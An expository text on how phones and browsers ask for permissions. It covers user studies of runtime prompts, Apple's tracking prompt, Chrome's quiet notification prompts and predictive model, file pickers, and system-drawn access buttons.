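Asking users for permission every 17 seconds would be impractical, so Android and iOS ask once and reuse the answer. For example, someone might give a social app full access to their location so they can tell a friend where they are. The same answer lets the app check their location that night.

People don't seem to foresee apps using data in the background. In an experiment described in *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, participants watched short slideshows of a mock app and said what data they expected it to use. Seeing the app use data in response to a tap didn't lead them to expect later background use.

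Wijesekera and colleagues tested how well a first answer predicted later ones, using cases where a participant judged the same app and permission twice. The two answers matched only 51.3% of the time. That is no better than chance, because two random answers would match about 55% of the time if people blocked 35% of requests (0.35² + 0.65² ≈ 0.55). When the app was also equally visible both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time. Each person judged only 10 to 15 screenshots, so there can't have been many repeated cases, and both figures are rough.

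*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger study, in which 131 people at the University at Buffalo used modified phones for an average of 32 days. About once a day, the phone told the participant that an app had just used some data and asked whether they would have allowed it. Participants gave 4,224 answers, and 60% were refusals. The answers had no effect on what the apps could do.

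The researchers used these answers to compare three ways of deciding permission requests. The install-time method allowed every request. The first-use method applied each person's first answer about an app and a permission to all later requests by that app for that permission. The third method used a classifier, a program the researchers trained on examples to predict whether each person would allow or refuse a request.

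The classifier started with the decisions of the other 130 participants, then learned from the new user's answers to 12 first-use prompts. Its inputs were the type of data, whether the requesting app was visible, which app was on the screen and how often the user had refused similar requests. If its confidence was low, the phone could ask the user.

Fifty-three percent of participants allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything. The others varied their answers and tended to refuse more often when they couldn't see the app. The error rates below are medians, and the classifier's rates for the two groups are approximate.

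| Way of deciding | Everyone | People who varied their answers | People who nearly always gave the same answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Install-time | 75.0% | 55.9% | 94.0% |
| First use | 15.4% | 35.5% | 6.7% |
| Classifier after 12 prompts | 3.2% | 20% | Close to 0% |

The classifier's overall error rate was 3.2%, but that figure includes people who refuse everything, who are easy to predict. For people whose answers depended on the situation, who needed the classifier most, it was wrong about one time in five, which is still much better than one time in three.

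First-use prompts probably do worse in practice than they did in this comparison. Android can show a prompt when an app only checks whether the phone has a location sensor, and then reuse the answer when the app reads the phone's location. In the earlier field study, 79% of first requests revealed no sensitive data.

The comparison has two larger weaknesses. Participants could refuse without losing anything, so the classifier learned what they said they wanted, which may differ from what they would choose if refusing stopped an app from working. Wijesekera and colleagues also assumed that developers wouldn't try to fool the classifier. If it allowed more requests from visible apps, a developer might find an excuse to keep an app visible.

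### How people answer real prompts

People refuse much less often when refusing has consequences. In *Exploring decision making with Android’s runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys*, Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues (2017) followed 157 Americans for six weeks on their own phones. Participants refused 16% of requests, compared with 60% in the hypothetical questions at Buffalo. The requests also differed, since a first-use prompt often appears when someone has just tapped a feature they want, while many of the Buffalo questions concerned apps working in the background.

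Participants often explained a decision just after making it, and could give several reasons. For refusals, they most often said that the app shouldn't need the permission (41%), that the app would probably work without it (40%) or that they could allow it later (40%). For approvals, the most common reason was wanting a feature that needed the permission (68%). Getting rid of the prompt was a reason for only 10% of approvals and 13% of refusals. These answers suggest that many participants considered what the app was for, though people may not admit to answering by reflex.

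Some approvals were reluctant. Immediately after 10% of them, participants disagreed with the statement that they didn't mind giving the app access. At the end of the study, the researchers described specific things that apps on each person's phone could do, such as see the photos stored there. Participants were uncomfortable with 29% of these. Some of the permissions had been granted before the study, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that people changed their minds. They may not have realized how much a permission covered.

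Cao and colleagues found almost the same refusal rate as the American study by Bonné and colleagues, 16.7% of about 36,000 decisions across ten countries and regions. The rate ranged from 12% in the United States to 25% in Argentina and 33% in Hong Kong, where the sample was small. Women refused 18% of requests and men 16%, a much smaller difference than in the American study, where women refused twice as often as men.

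The true refusal rate may be somewhat higher, because participants had to let the researchers' app monitor their screens for 30 days, which would put off many people who care about privacy. Another 2,207 people joined but left before the end.

Participants refused 26.9% of the requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they said they had. The researchers asked about expectations just after each decision, so some people may have called a request unexpected because they had refused it. Asking when people installed an app avoids this problem, and by that measure the refusal rates were closer, at 14.2% for unexpected requests and 10.2% for expected ones. But people predicted poorly at that point, and most of the permissions they expected were never requested. The real effect of surprise may therefore lie between the two results.

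Even by the larger figure, people allowed 73% of the requests that surprised them. Some of these requests were no doubt legitimate, but surprise alone usually didn't make people refuse.

### Whether explanations help

Developers can add a sentence to an iPhone permission prompt to explain why the app is requesting access. *The effect of developer-specified explanations for permission requests on smartphone user behavior* (Tan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2014) tested these explanations in an online study of 772 smartphone users. According to Xu's summary in *Ubiquitous and Mobile Computing CS 528*, 568 participants approved 74% of requests with an explanation and 66% of those without.

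The content of the explanation made little difference to whether people approved a request. Participants also saw a prompt from an invented app called Party Planner with one of 14 explanations. They rated some explanations higher than others, but approval rates didn't differ significantly between explanations. An explanation may make a request look more legitimate without helping people judge it.

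Cao and colleagues reported a larger effect on real phones. People refused 7.1% of requests that followed an explanation and 15.4% of the others. But many Android apps show the explanation in their own dialog, with a "Not now" button. If the user presses it, the app may never show the official prompt, and the main figures leave out the refusal. The researchers found 540 such refusals. The 7.1% comes from about 1,800 explained requests, or roughly 128 refusals, so counting the other 540 as refused requests would raise the rate to about 28%. This correction is crude, because the same person may have dismissed a message several times, but it is large enough to reverse the result.

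In a 2026 experiment, Berke and Johnson compared prompts with no reason, a helpful reason, an empty one ("Your location is needed for app functionality") and one that mentioned advertising. They found no effect from the reason given. Only 32% of participants could identify the last reason they had seen, and even among them, the reason made no significant difference.

The type of app mattered far more. Participants refused location access to the ride-sharing app 2.4% of the time, to the news app 16.9% and to a wallpaper app 42.9%. Most people could evidently tell which app had a use for their location, yet 57% still gave it to the wallpaper app, which didn't need it. Participants only imagined using these apps, so they may have granted access more readily than they would with their own location.

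Explanations could still be useful in other ways. Smith and Jain (2027) report in *When Android Apps Request Location with a Reason* that explanations could improve people's opinion of Android, as long as they didn't mention advertising. Most of the 323 developers they surveyed supported making explanations compulsory, but some worried that apps would lie. That worry is justified. Cao and colleagues cite an analysis of about 83,000 Android apps, which found that a significant proportion of explanations gave the wrong purpose.

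### Apple's tracking prompt

The iPhone's tracking prompt gets far more refusals than other phone permission prompts. Since iOS 14.5, released in April 2021, apps have had to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, for example to advertise shoes that someone looked at elsewhere. The choices are "Ask App Not to Track" and "Allow". If the user refuses, iOS withholds the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies recognize the same phone in different apps. Apple's rules also forbid other ways of tracking, but iOS can't reliably prevent them, so for those methods a refusal is only a request to the app.

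Companies that measure advertising have mostly reported approval rates between about a quarter and a half. The figures vary partly because people can refuse all tracking requests in advance through a setting. If 30 out of 100 users have done this and 28 of the other 70 press "Allow", the approval rate is 40% among those who saw a prompt but 28% among all users.

The high refusal rate makes sense because people told Bonné and colleagues that they mostly approved requests to get a feature, and tracking doesn't give them one. Apple's prompt also states how the data will be used, while most prompts name only a resource, such as the camera.

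Advertisers and app makers object that "track" is a loaded word and that Apple describes its own personalized advertising in gentler terms. Apple replies that it doesn't track people across other companies' apps and websites, and that it asks separately before using their data to personalize its own ads. In a preliminary assessment in February 2025, Germany's competition authority questioned this distinction because Apple's definition of tracking lets the company combine data from its many services.

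France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. The authority accepted the aim of protecting privacy but objected to how the prompt worked. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy European privacy law, so app makers had to show their own consent request too. As a result, users had to agree twice to allow tracking, though a single refusal was enough to block it. Italy's authority fined Apple about €98 million that December, also because of the double request.

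These decisions concern fairness to competitors, and a prompt can be unfair to them while still giving users the result they want. Probably few people would choose tracking under any wording, because they gain little from it. But the wording and the extra step may well have raised the refusal rate, so the rate is an imperfect measure of what people prefer. By the end of 2025, Apple had proposed more neutral wording to the German authority, with similar designs for its own prompt and the one other companies must use.

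## Browser sandboxes and website notification requests

Opening a news page can start dozens of scripts from companies the user has never heard of. The browser runs them without asking the user because they run in a sandbox and can reach very little. Websites need permission only for a few things outside the sandbox, such as the camera, the user's location and notifications, which are messages a site can send after the user has left it. Notification requests became so common that people refused or ignored nearly all of them. Since 2019, browser makers have hidden many of these requests, in some cases because a model predicts that the user will refuse.

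### Trusting a publisher or confining the code

In 1996, Microsoft introduced ActiveX controls, small programs that a web page could install, for example to play video. Internet Explorer checked a control's digital signature and showed a prompt naming its publisher. If the user accepted, the control ran like any other Windows program, with all the user's rights.

A signature doesn't show what a program does. In the year ActiveX came out, the programmer Fred McLain signed a control named Exploder with a valid certificate, and it shut down the computer of anyone who accepted it. Even a well-meant control could be dangerous, because a malicious page could exploit a flaw in it to use its rights. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser it released in 2015.

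An ordinary web script can change its page, draw pictures and fetch data from the web, but the browser doesn't let it open arbitrary files on the user's disk. Under the same-origin policy, a script on one site's page also can't read another site's pages, so a game in one tab can't read the email in another.

These limits fail if the browser has a flaw, and programs that large always have some. Chrome has therefore run pages in separate processes since its launch in 2008. A process is a running program whose memory the operating system keeps separate from that of other programs. The process that displays a page, called a renderer, has very few rights. To save a file or turn on the camera, it must send a request to the main browser process, which checks whether the page has permission. An attacker who takes over a renderer can run any code there, but still can't open the user's documents without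 finding a second flaw, in the main process or the operating system.

At first, one renderer process could hold pages from several sites. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a weakness in computer processors that could let a script read other data in its own process. Later that year, Chrome began giving each site its own process on desktop computers, and Firefox followed in 2021. If a recipe site embeds a frame from a bank, the frame now runs in a separate process, which keeps the bank's data out of the memory used by the recipe site's scripts.

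Most scripts can do so little damage inside the browser's sandbox that a prompt for each one would waste users' time. The sandbox doesn't stop phishing, though, so browsers still need warnings for that.

Some website features need access to things outside the page, such as the camera for a video call or the user's location for a map. Chrome also requires permission before a site contacts devices on the user's local network, according to Chrome Platform Status. At a 2018 workshop held by the W3C, which develops web standards, participants recognized that some features may be too dangerous to add even with a permission prompt.

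### How notification requests became a nuisance

Chrome added website notifications in 2015. They suit chat and delivery services, but they also give any site a way to bring visitors back. A site loses almost nothing by asking, so many requested permission as soon as a page loaded, before visitors could know whether they wanted notifications.

*Protecting Chrome users from abusive notifications* (Chromium Blog, 2020) describes sites that withheld their content until visitors allowed notifications, and notifications that promoted malware or were meant to trick people into giving up private information. *Shhh...be quiet!* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google employees, reports that notifications accounted for 74% of all permission prompts in Chrome by March 2020.

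Mozilla's *Reducing Notification Permission Prompt Spam in Firefox* (2019) reports that the test version of Firefox showed about 18 million notification prompts in a month. People allowed fewer than 3% of these prompts and left the site immediately after almost 19% of them. They allowed about 85% of requests for the camera or microphone, probably because those usually appear when someone is trying to make a call.

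The numbers were much larger in the standard version of Firefox, which showed 1.45 billion notification prompts in one month. Users accepted 23.66 million of them, or 1.6%, and clicked "Not Now" about 500 million times. If each click took two seconds, users spent about 280,000 hours turning down notifications.

### Firefox requires a click first

In 2019, Mozilla tested showing notification prompts only after the user had clicked or pressed a key on the page. For four weeks that April, the experimental Nightly version of Firefox automatically refused all other notification requests. It gave users no sign of this for the first two weeks, then showed an icon in the address bar that they could click to see the prompt. Mozilla also left prompts unrestricted in the standard version and recorded how a random 0.1% of its users responded to them.

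In November of that year, Mozilla reported that Nightly users allowed 52% of first-time requests with the restriction in place. In the standard version, existing users allowed 24% of first-time requests that followed a click or keystroke, and new users allowed 56%. Users did not accept about 99% of all notification prompts in that version.

The click probably explains only part of this difference. A site that waits for a click may have offered a "Notify me" button, so the people who see its prompt have already shown interest. The approval rate also leaves out anyone who would have allowed a request that Firefox hid. Mozilla reported a large fall in the number of prompts, but didn't say how many approvals were lost as a result.

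Mozilla adopted the restriction in Firefox 72. Users could still allow a hidden request by clicking an icon in the address bar. Firefox 70 had already replaced the "Not Now" button with "Never", because few people changed their minds after clicking "Not Now". About 85% of approvals came from users who had never clicked it on that site.

Safari had required a click before a site could request notification permission since March 2019, and website developers complained. In *Many bugs introduced in Safari push notifications* (collimarco91, 2019), a developer from Pushpad, which provides notification services to websites, said the change had broken thousands of sites. He predicted that sites would respond by showing their own pop-up before the browser's prompt. Mozilla encouraged sites to explain their request on the page first, as long as they didn't imitate the browser's own prompts. Any recent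 click can satisfy the rule, so a site can still interrupt someone who only meant to follow a link.

### Chrome's quieter prompts

Google kept the full prompt for most people and designed a less noticeable one for requests users were likely to refuse. This quiet prompt was a crossed-out bell in the address bar on computers and, on Android, a small bar that let the user keep reading. The site could not send notifications unless the user opened the quiet prompt and allowed them.

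Bilogrevic and colleagues first examined how more than 300 million Chrome users had responded to over 800 million full prompts. Users allowed 10% of the prompts on computers and 21% on Android. The average Android user refused 54% and ignored 3%, while the average computer user refused 15% and ignored 36%. Much of this difference probably arose because the Android prompt blocked the page until the user answered. The researchers suspected that some people answered just to reach the site, so some approvals may have been unwanted.

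In a week-long test in September 2019, quiet prompts cut approval rates by between 79% and 98%, depending on the design. Google chose designs that had cut approvals by 79% on computers and 89% on Android. These reductions were too large for Google to give everyone the quiet prompt, so it looked for rules that would limit the prompt to requests people were unlikely to want. Microsoft later turned on the quiet prompt for all Edge users.

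One rule picked out unpopular sites. For each site, Google calculated

explicit denial rate = refusals / (refusals + approvals)

Google counted only explicit answers in a site's denial rate because it considered them the clearest evidence of what people wanted. If a site shows 10,000 prompts, and people refuse 700, allow 300 and ignore or close the rest, its explicit denial rate is 70%, although people refused only 7% of the prompts.

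A site went on the list if it had shown at least 1,000 prompts in 28 days, its rate was above 49%, and it ranked among the worst 5% of sites. It also had to stay above these thresholds for some time. The first lists had about 500 sites for computers and 2,000 for Android. To give sites a way off the list, Chrome still showed the full prompt to 30% of visitors to listed sites, and removed a site if its rate improved.

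Under another rule, anyone who refused three notification requests in a row within 28 days, on any sites, got quiet prompts on every site. This applied to 14% of users on computers and 28% on Android. People could also turn quiet prompts on or off themselves, according to Chromium Blog's *Introducing quieter permission UI for notifications* (2020).

Google tested the rules together for ten days in March 2020 on more than 40 million people. Half got only full prompts, and the rest got quiet prompts when one of the rules applied.

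| Average response per user | Computer, full prompts only | Computer, with quiet prompts | Android, full prompts only | Android, with quiet prompts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Allowed | 10.0% | 9.8% | 20.1% | 19.1% |
| Refused | 14.5% | 11.5% | 56.1% | 38.5% |
| Ignored | 39.6% | 44.4% | 4% | 20% |

On Android, the average refusal rate fell by about 18 percentage points and the average approval rate by one. That is a good trade if the aim is to spare people unwanted interruptions. Bilogrevic and colleagues estimate that approvals fell by no more than about 5%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. If every website counts equally, regardless of traffic, the Android approval rate fell from 29.8% to 27.1%, a relative drop of about 9%.

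### Predicting the answer

The rules for quiet prompts applied to few requests. The site lists covered only 1% to 3% of requests, and people who had refused three times got quiet prompts even on sites they might like. *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that replaced the three-refusals rule. The model also handles location requests.

The model is a small neural network that runs on the user's device. Google trained it on data from people who had agreed to share their browsing information. Its inputs are the type of permission, the kind of device, how many full prompts the user has seen in the past 28 days and how often they allowed, refused, closed or ignored them. Another input is whether the user clicked or pressed a key on the page in the five seconds before the request. The inputs do not include which site made the request.

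When a site requests permission, Chrome goes through these steps:

1. If the site is on the list of those with the lowest approval rates, show only a small icon.
2. Otherwise, if the user has chosen quieter messages, show the quiet prompt.
3. Otherwise, if the user has seen at least four full prompts in 28 days and the model predicts that they are very unlikely to allow the request, show the quiet prompt.
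4. Otherwise, show the full prompt.

The 28-day limit stops Chrome from hiding requests from a user forever. Quiet prompts don't count towards the threshold of four, so a user who gets only quiet prompts eventually falls below it and sees full prompts again. Chrome also ignores the model's output for a small share of requests, partly to collect new training data.

In June 2023, Harbach and colleagues analysed more than 20 million permission requests on computers. Chrome used the model for 43% of notification requests and hid 96% of those, or about 41% of all notification requests. It also used the model to hide about 19% of all location requests.

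Users allowed only 1% of the requests that the model hid, which the researchers report as 99% precision. That figure overstates the model's precision because it counts people who never noticed the quiet prompt as correct predictions. Google had tuned the model so that users would have allowed no more than 5% of the hidden requests in a full prompt. In the 2019 test, the quiet design for computers cut approvals by 79%. If 5% of people would have allowed a full prompt, about 1% would still allow the quiet one (0.05 × 0.21 ≈ 0.01). The 1% result is therefore consistent with users missing about four in every 100 hidden requests that they would have allowed in a full prompt. This estimate is rough because Google had changed the design since 2019.

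### Whether hiding a request decides it

For a website, a hidden request normally has the same result as a refusal. Browser makers reply that users can still click the icon to allow the request. To find out whether people knew this, Harbach and colleagues surveyed Chrome users just after a quiet prompt appeared. They collected 13,109 responses from 156 countries, although only 1.3% of the people invited took part.

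Having requests hidden was at least moderately helpful to 84% of respondents, while 10% felt very or extremely uneasy about it. But 51% hadn't noticed the quiet prompt before the survey, and only 40% chose a useful first step for allowing the request. A quarter said they were very or extremely likely to want to allow it, compared with the 1% who did. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour often differs from their stated intentions. That may explain part of the gap, but many respondents also didn't know how to allow the request.

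The model is most likely to be wrong about popular, well-run sites. In January 2020, users allowed 82.3% of notification requests from Google News, according to Chrome for Developers. Harbach and colleagues found that even people who often refused requests elsewhere were more likely to accept them on a sample of 15 popular sites. They suggested giving the model each site's approval rate and changing the quiet prompt's text from "Notifications blocked" to "Use notifications?".

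Website developers had a more specific complaint about Chrome on phones. Colli (2022), also from Pushpad, reported that it blocked notifications even after a user had clicked to subscribe on the page. He asked for the web standard to require a prompt in such cases. Cáceres (2022), replying in the standard's public discussion, said the standard already required browsers to get consent through a user interface, and called Chrome's behaviour a bug. But Beverloo (2022), a Google engineer, had argued earlier that summer that a browser could validly show no prompt at all. He said that only about a quarter of requests in Chrome followed a click or similar action.

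Beverloo's reading makes sense if the rule exists to stop sites from getting permission without consent, since a hidden request gives them nothing. But it doesn't answer Colli's complaint. Someone who has just clicked "Subscribe" has made their wishes clear, and past refusals on other sites are a poor reason to override them. Wrongly hiding a notification request usually does little harm, because the user only misses some messages. But hiding a location request can stop a map from working properly, and the user may not realize why.

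### Chrome, Firefox and Safari in 2026

Firefox and Safari require a user action before a site can request permission to send notifications. In Firefox, the request must come within five seconds of the action, according to Harbach's *Websites Need Your Permission Too* (2024). Safari on iPhones is stricter, and since 2023 has let a site request notifications only after the user has added the site to the home screen.

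Google has moved closer to the same rule. Venkat (2026) reported in *Chrome for Android tests gesture-only permission prompts to block notification popups* that in January 2026 Google was testing a version of Chrome that silences notification and location requests unless the user has interacted with the page. Agarwal and Sartori (2026), in *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, announced a smaller prompt for Chrome 155 that no longer blocks the page. The prompt disappears if the user doesn't answer, but they can subscribe later through the site's settings. Google says people understand it about as well as the old prompt.

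Chrome, Firefox and Safari can all give a site temporary access to the camera, microphone or location. Chrome has offered "Allow this time" since 2023, Firefox makes permission temporary unless the user ticks a box, and Safari normally asks again on a later visit. One-time permission wouldn't help with notifications, which are meant to reach people after the visit ends.

Chrome withdraws a site's notification permission when users no longer seem to want its notifications. It began removing unused permissions such as camera access in 2023, according to Android Authority's *Here's how Chrome is quietly tackling annoying website notification spam* (2026). In October 2025, Google extended this to notification permission for sites that send many notifications to people who rarely respond. Users interact with fewer than 1% of all notifications, according to Agarwal's *Reducing notification overload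 for a quieter browsing experience in Chrome*. Chrome tells users when it removes a permission, and they can restore it or turn the feature off. In Google's tests, total clicks on notifications hardly changed, which suggests that the feature mostly removed messages people were ignoring.

Google also removes permission from networks of sites that work together to send scams, and limits disruptive sites to 1,000 messages a minute. Buonomo, Li and Davawala (2026), in *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*, report that Google's measures cut notifications on Android by more than 7 billion a day in 2026. They don't give the total before the cut or say how many of those notifications people would have wanted.

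## Access granted by choosing a file or pressing a button

When someone picks a document in a program's "Open" window, the operating system can treat that choice as permission for the program to open that file and no other, so it doesn't need a separate prompt. Macs and phones share files, photos and contacts this way, and Android, iOS and Chrome have added buttons that work similarly for location or the camera. The method relies on an action that shows what the user wants, so it works poorly for background access and for clicks made by software.

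### The file picker

On a traditional desktop, a word processor can read every file its user can, and the Open window only helps the user find one. A sandboxed word processor can't read any of the user's documents at first. When the user clicks Open, the operating system shows the window in a process that the word processor doesn't control. If the user picks `lease.doc`, the system gives the word processor access to that file but not to the tax return in the same folder.

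The user does nothing new. A prompt asking whether the word processor may open `lease.doc` would only make them repeat themselves.

Experimental desktops worked this way before commercial ones did. They used capabilities, which are tokens that identify a resource and carry the right to use it. In CapDesk, one such desktop, a program started with little more than its own files and gained access to others when the user selected them. Polaris, from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories, did much the same for ordinary Windows XP programs. It ran each program in a restricted account and copied in only the file the user had chosen. A virus in a spreadsheet could ruin that spreadsheet or send its contents over the network, but it couldn't search the rest of the disk.

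According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, macOS extends an app's sandbox to include whatever the user selects in an open or save window, or drags onto the app's Dock icon. Choosing a folder gives the app access to everything inside it, including nested folders. An app can also save a bookmark that lets it reopen the file after a restart, so a single choice may last for months.

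Phones have pickers for photos and contacts. Google introduced Android's photo picker with Android 13, and according to its store policy, an app that uses the picker needs no permission to read the phone's storage. Developers could still ignore the picker and request access to the whole photo collection, so Google Play now restricts that broader permission, typically to apps such as galleries. The contact picker in Android 17 also limits which details an app receives about each contact. Android Authority reports that an app can request only phone numbers, for example, and then gets them only for the contacts the user selects.

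### Buttons that belong to the operating system

In 2004, Ka-Ping Yee proposed aligning security with usability by inferring permission from what users already do. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) applied this principle to cameras, location, text messages and other resources that have no file to pick.

A notes app that lets people insert photos can leave a space on its page and ask the operating system to put a camera button there. The system draws the button, receives the press, takes the picture and hands it to the app, which never controls the camera. Roesner and colleagues call such a button an access control gadget. A malicious app would try to get presses the user didn't intend, so the system has to protect the button.

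| What a malicious app might try | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Draw a fake camera button | Nothing, because a fake button isn't connected to the camera |
| Change the real button's label | Keeps the app from altering anything inside the button |
| Cover part of the button | Turns the button grey and disables it until it is fully visible |
| Make the button appear just as the user is about to click | Activates it only after 200 milliseconds in the same place |
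| Send the button a fake click | Accepts input only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen |
| Put the button in an advertisement inside another app | Disables it unless the surrounding app has allowed it |

The system has to control the whole button, including its appearance. An earlier design let apps draw their own copy and paste buttons and relied on a system-controlled label beside the cursor to show what each button did. When Roesner and colleagues tested this design on 139 people, 61% reported not noticing the label, and attacks with misleading buttons succeeded in 87% of trials.

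Each button press gives the app only as much access as the action needs. For a photo, the system takes the picture immediately, so the app can't use the permission later, when the camera points at something else. For a video, access lasts from one press of the record button to the next. A map app can follow the user's location until they end the session or close the app. An app that needs both camera and location can show a combined button, but the system offers only a few fixed combinations, because otherwise an app could get every permission with one press.

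### How much the buttons would help

Roesner and colleagues added their buttons to a research operating system. To estimate the benefit, they reviewed 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that involved access to the user's data or devices. They judged that their design would have prevented 61 of the 70, but this estimate did not come from a test against attackers.

The researchers also examined 100 popular Android apps and found 143 uses of resources such as the camera, contacts and location. In 89 of these (62%), the access directly followed a user's action. Ninety-one apps needed only this kind of access for their intended functions, and the researchers found ways for four more to work without permanent access. The total of 95 assumes that apps can do without the 31 uses that were unrelated to their main purpose, such as advertising, or had no purpose the researchers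 could find, and developers who depend on advertising income might dispute that.

The buttons would also have made phones behave more as people expected. In a survey of 186 people, most thought an app couldn't use the camera or send a text message before they pressed the relevant button. They were mostly wrong about Android apps of that time. Most respondents knew that apps could read their location without a press, but thought apps shouldn't be able to. The sample was 83% male and nearly all had used smartphones, so it may not represent the public well.

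A genuine press doesn't prove that the user understood what it allowed. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are real location buttons, so players share their location by making a move. They argue that apps can trick users into accepting prompts too, and that such a blatant trick would expose the app's maker to legal action. The legal risk may deter an established company, but probably not an anonymous developer. The researchers didn't test how often players would be fooled.

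### Four methods and the order to try them

*How to Ask for Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) advises designers to choose a method separately for each permission. At the time, Android's installation lists covered 124 permissions, while iOS had runtime prompts for two. The paper ranks four methods by how much of the user's attention they take and recommends using the first that fits.

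1. **Automatic grant**, if the user can easily undo the action or if abuse would only be annoying. The system should show which app was responsible, so that the user can remove it.
2. **Trusted interface**, if the user normally starts the action or can adjust it. This includes pickers, buttons drawn by the system, and review screens such as an editable preview of a text message.
3. **Runtime dialog**, if neither of the first two methods fits but the user can answer when the need arises. An example is a security app that has just detected malware.
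4. **Install-time warning**, if the app must be able to act later without the user's immediate approval.

A trusted interface ranks above a dialog because pressing "Send" is already part of sending a message, whereas a dialog interrupts the user. Each unnecessary dialog also adds to habituation, as do install-time warnings, which appear before the user has tried the app.

Applying these questions to four permissions shows that different uses of the same resource can need different methods.

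| What the app does | Easily undone, or merely annoying? | Does the user start or adjust it? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the wallpaper | Yes | Not needed | Automatic grant, with an undo option |
| Takes a photo for a note | No | Yes | Camera button |
| Finds shops near the user | No | Yes | Location button |
| Gives a reminder when the user reaches a shop | No | No | Install-time warning |
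| Sends a paid message the user wrote | No | Yes | Send button or review screen |
| Texts a reply to every missed call | No | No | Install-time warning |

The reminder and the automatic reply get install-time warnings because the user may not be looking at the phone when the app acts. Phones now handle some of these cases better by requesting access to background location while the user is setting up the feature.

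Even the camera button doesn't suit every app. A cycling app might take a photo every few hundred metres, and the rider wouldn't want to press a button each time. Felt and colleagues propose that it use the video button instead, with a recording notice that flashes until the ride is over. An app that previews a sepia filter needs the camera's picture before the user presses anything, so the system would have to apply the filter itself. The system's Send button for paid messages can name the recipient, but a user who doesn't recognize a premium-rate number would also need to see the price.

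*How to Ask for Permission* applied its questions to 83 smartphone permissions and assigned 55% to automatic grants, 23% to trusted interfaces, 16% to runtime dialogs and 6% to install-time warnings. The shares depend on how one divides the permissions. Slides of the same title by Felt, Egelman and colleagues list 76 permissions and put 60% in the automatic group. Both counts support the main claim that most permissions don't require interrupting the user.

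To check their scheme, the researchers tried 20 popular free iPhone apps and worked out what users would see under it. The apps would have shown an average of 0.25 runtime dialogs each, and none would have needed more than one. Only three apps would have had to change their design to use trusted buttons or pickers. Nobody used a phone built this way, so the exercise shows that the scheme was practical but not that people would make better decisions with it.

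Felt and colleagues would have let apps send notifications without asking the user, because they considered an unwanted notification a minor annoyance. That choice looks worse in hindsight, since websites later abused notifications on a large scale. But they had also warned against automatic grants where many developers have a motive for abuse, so the fault lies more in how they classified notifications than in their framework.

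They also warned against offering two methods for the same permission. Android developers could already pass a message to the system's messaging screen, but many preferred to request permission for their apps to send it directly. If a less private method remains available, designers have to give developers a reason to avoid it.

### Location buttons on phones

Apple has offered developers a location button since iOS 15, released in 2021. Apple's *CLLocationButton* describes it as a way to grant one-time access each time someone uses a particular feature.

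Google announced a similar button for Android 17 in March 2026. The system draws the button, and developers can change its colours and shape but must choose its label from a fixed list, according to Google's *Request session-based location access with the location button*. It gives the app the user's precise location for one session and is meant to spare people repeated "Only this time" prompts. Google Play requires the button in apps that target Android 17 and need location only for single sessions, which gives developers the incentive that Felt and colleagues thought necessary. On older phones, a similar-looking button brings up the ordinary prompt.

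### Chrome's buttons for location, camera and microphone

Websites can now include comparable buttons in Chrome. Google first tested a single HTML element, or page component, that handled several permissions, in versions 126 to 143. According to Google's *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026), Apple and Mozilla responded that one element for everything was too complex, so Google split it into separate elements.

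The location element arrived in Chrome 144 in January 2026. A combined element for camera and microphone took longer. By May, Google had paused its launch and extended the trial, according to notes in *Media Capture Capability Elements (part of PEPC)* from the W3C TAG, a group that reviews the design of web standards. The element came out in Chrome 151 on 28 July (Google, 2026). Separate camera and microphone elements followed in Chrome 153, which Google (2026) announced on 8 September. MDN's *&lt;geolocation&gt;*, a reference page for web developers, still labels the location element experimental. Sites can provide an ordinary button for browsers that don't recognize the new element.

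Chrome protects these elements with rules much like those of Roesner and colleagues. The text must contrast with its background, the button can't be transparent, and Chrome limits its size and distortion. Google's announcement and *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element* (Viana and Le, 2026) include results that five companies reported from the trial.

| Company | Reported result |
|---|---|
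| Cisco | After a first refusal, more than 65% of users granted access with the element, against about 10% with ordinary prompts |
| Google Meet | 131% more users restored access after refusing it, and "mic not working" feedback fell by 17% |
| Zoom | 46.9% fewer camera and microphone errors |
| Immobiliare.it | 20% more successful location requests |
| ZapImóveis | 54.4% of users with a blocked permission restored it when they saw the element |

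The results suggest that the buttons help people who blocked their microphone by mistake. These people often can't find the setting that turns it back on, and can now click the button in the page instead. But the figures come from companies that wanted the access, and they don't include the number of users. They also count every grant as a success, even when someone had refused on purpose and later gave in.

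Chrome's elements also do less than the buttons in the research system. The first click normally leads to a permission prompt instead of replacing one. Once the user has granted lasting access to their location, a site can set the element to fetch it whenever the page loads, without another click. The click is still good evidence that the user wants the feature now. Chrome normally blocks a site's location requests for a week after the user has dismissed three, but a click on the element overrides that block. Developers of notification services had wanted similar treatment for their "Subscribe" buttons, which these elements don't cover.

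### Access that no gesture matches

A backup program has to read every file on the disk, including files created later, so the user can't pick them one by one. On a Mac, the user has to turn on full disk access in the system settings, because an app can't grant it to itself. Picking files individually is less of a problem for someone who needs fifty files from a folder, but they will probably select the whole folder, which also gives the app everything else in it.

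Roesner and colleagues suggested a schedule button for regular tasks. A user who sets a backup for every 12 hours would also be granting access for those times. But some apps react to events that nobody can schedule, such as an incoming text message, and these apps still need permanent access. For background access, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* recommends a separate authorization, perhaps when the user launches the app.

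Choosing a file also doesn't limit what the app does with it afterwards. An app that receives one photo through a picker can upload it anywhere its network access allows.

### Clicks that no person makes

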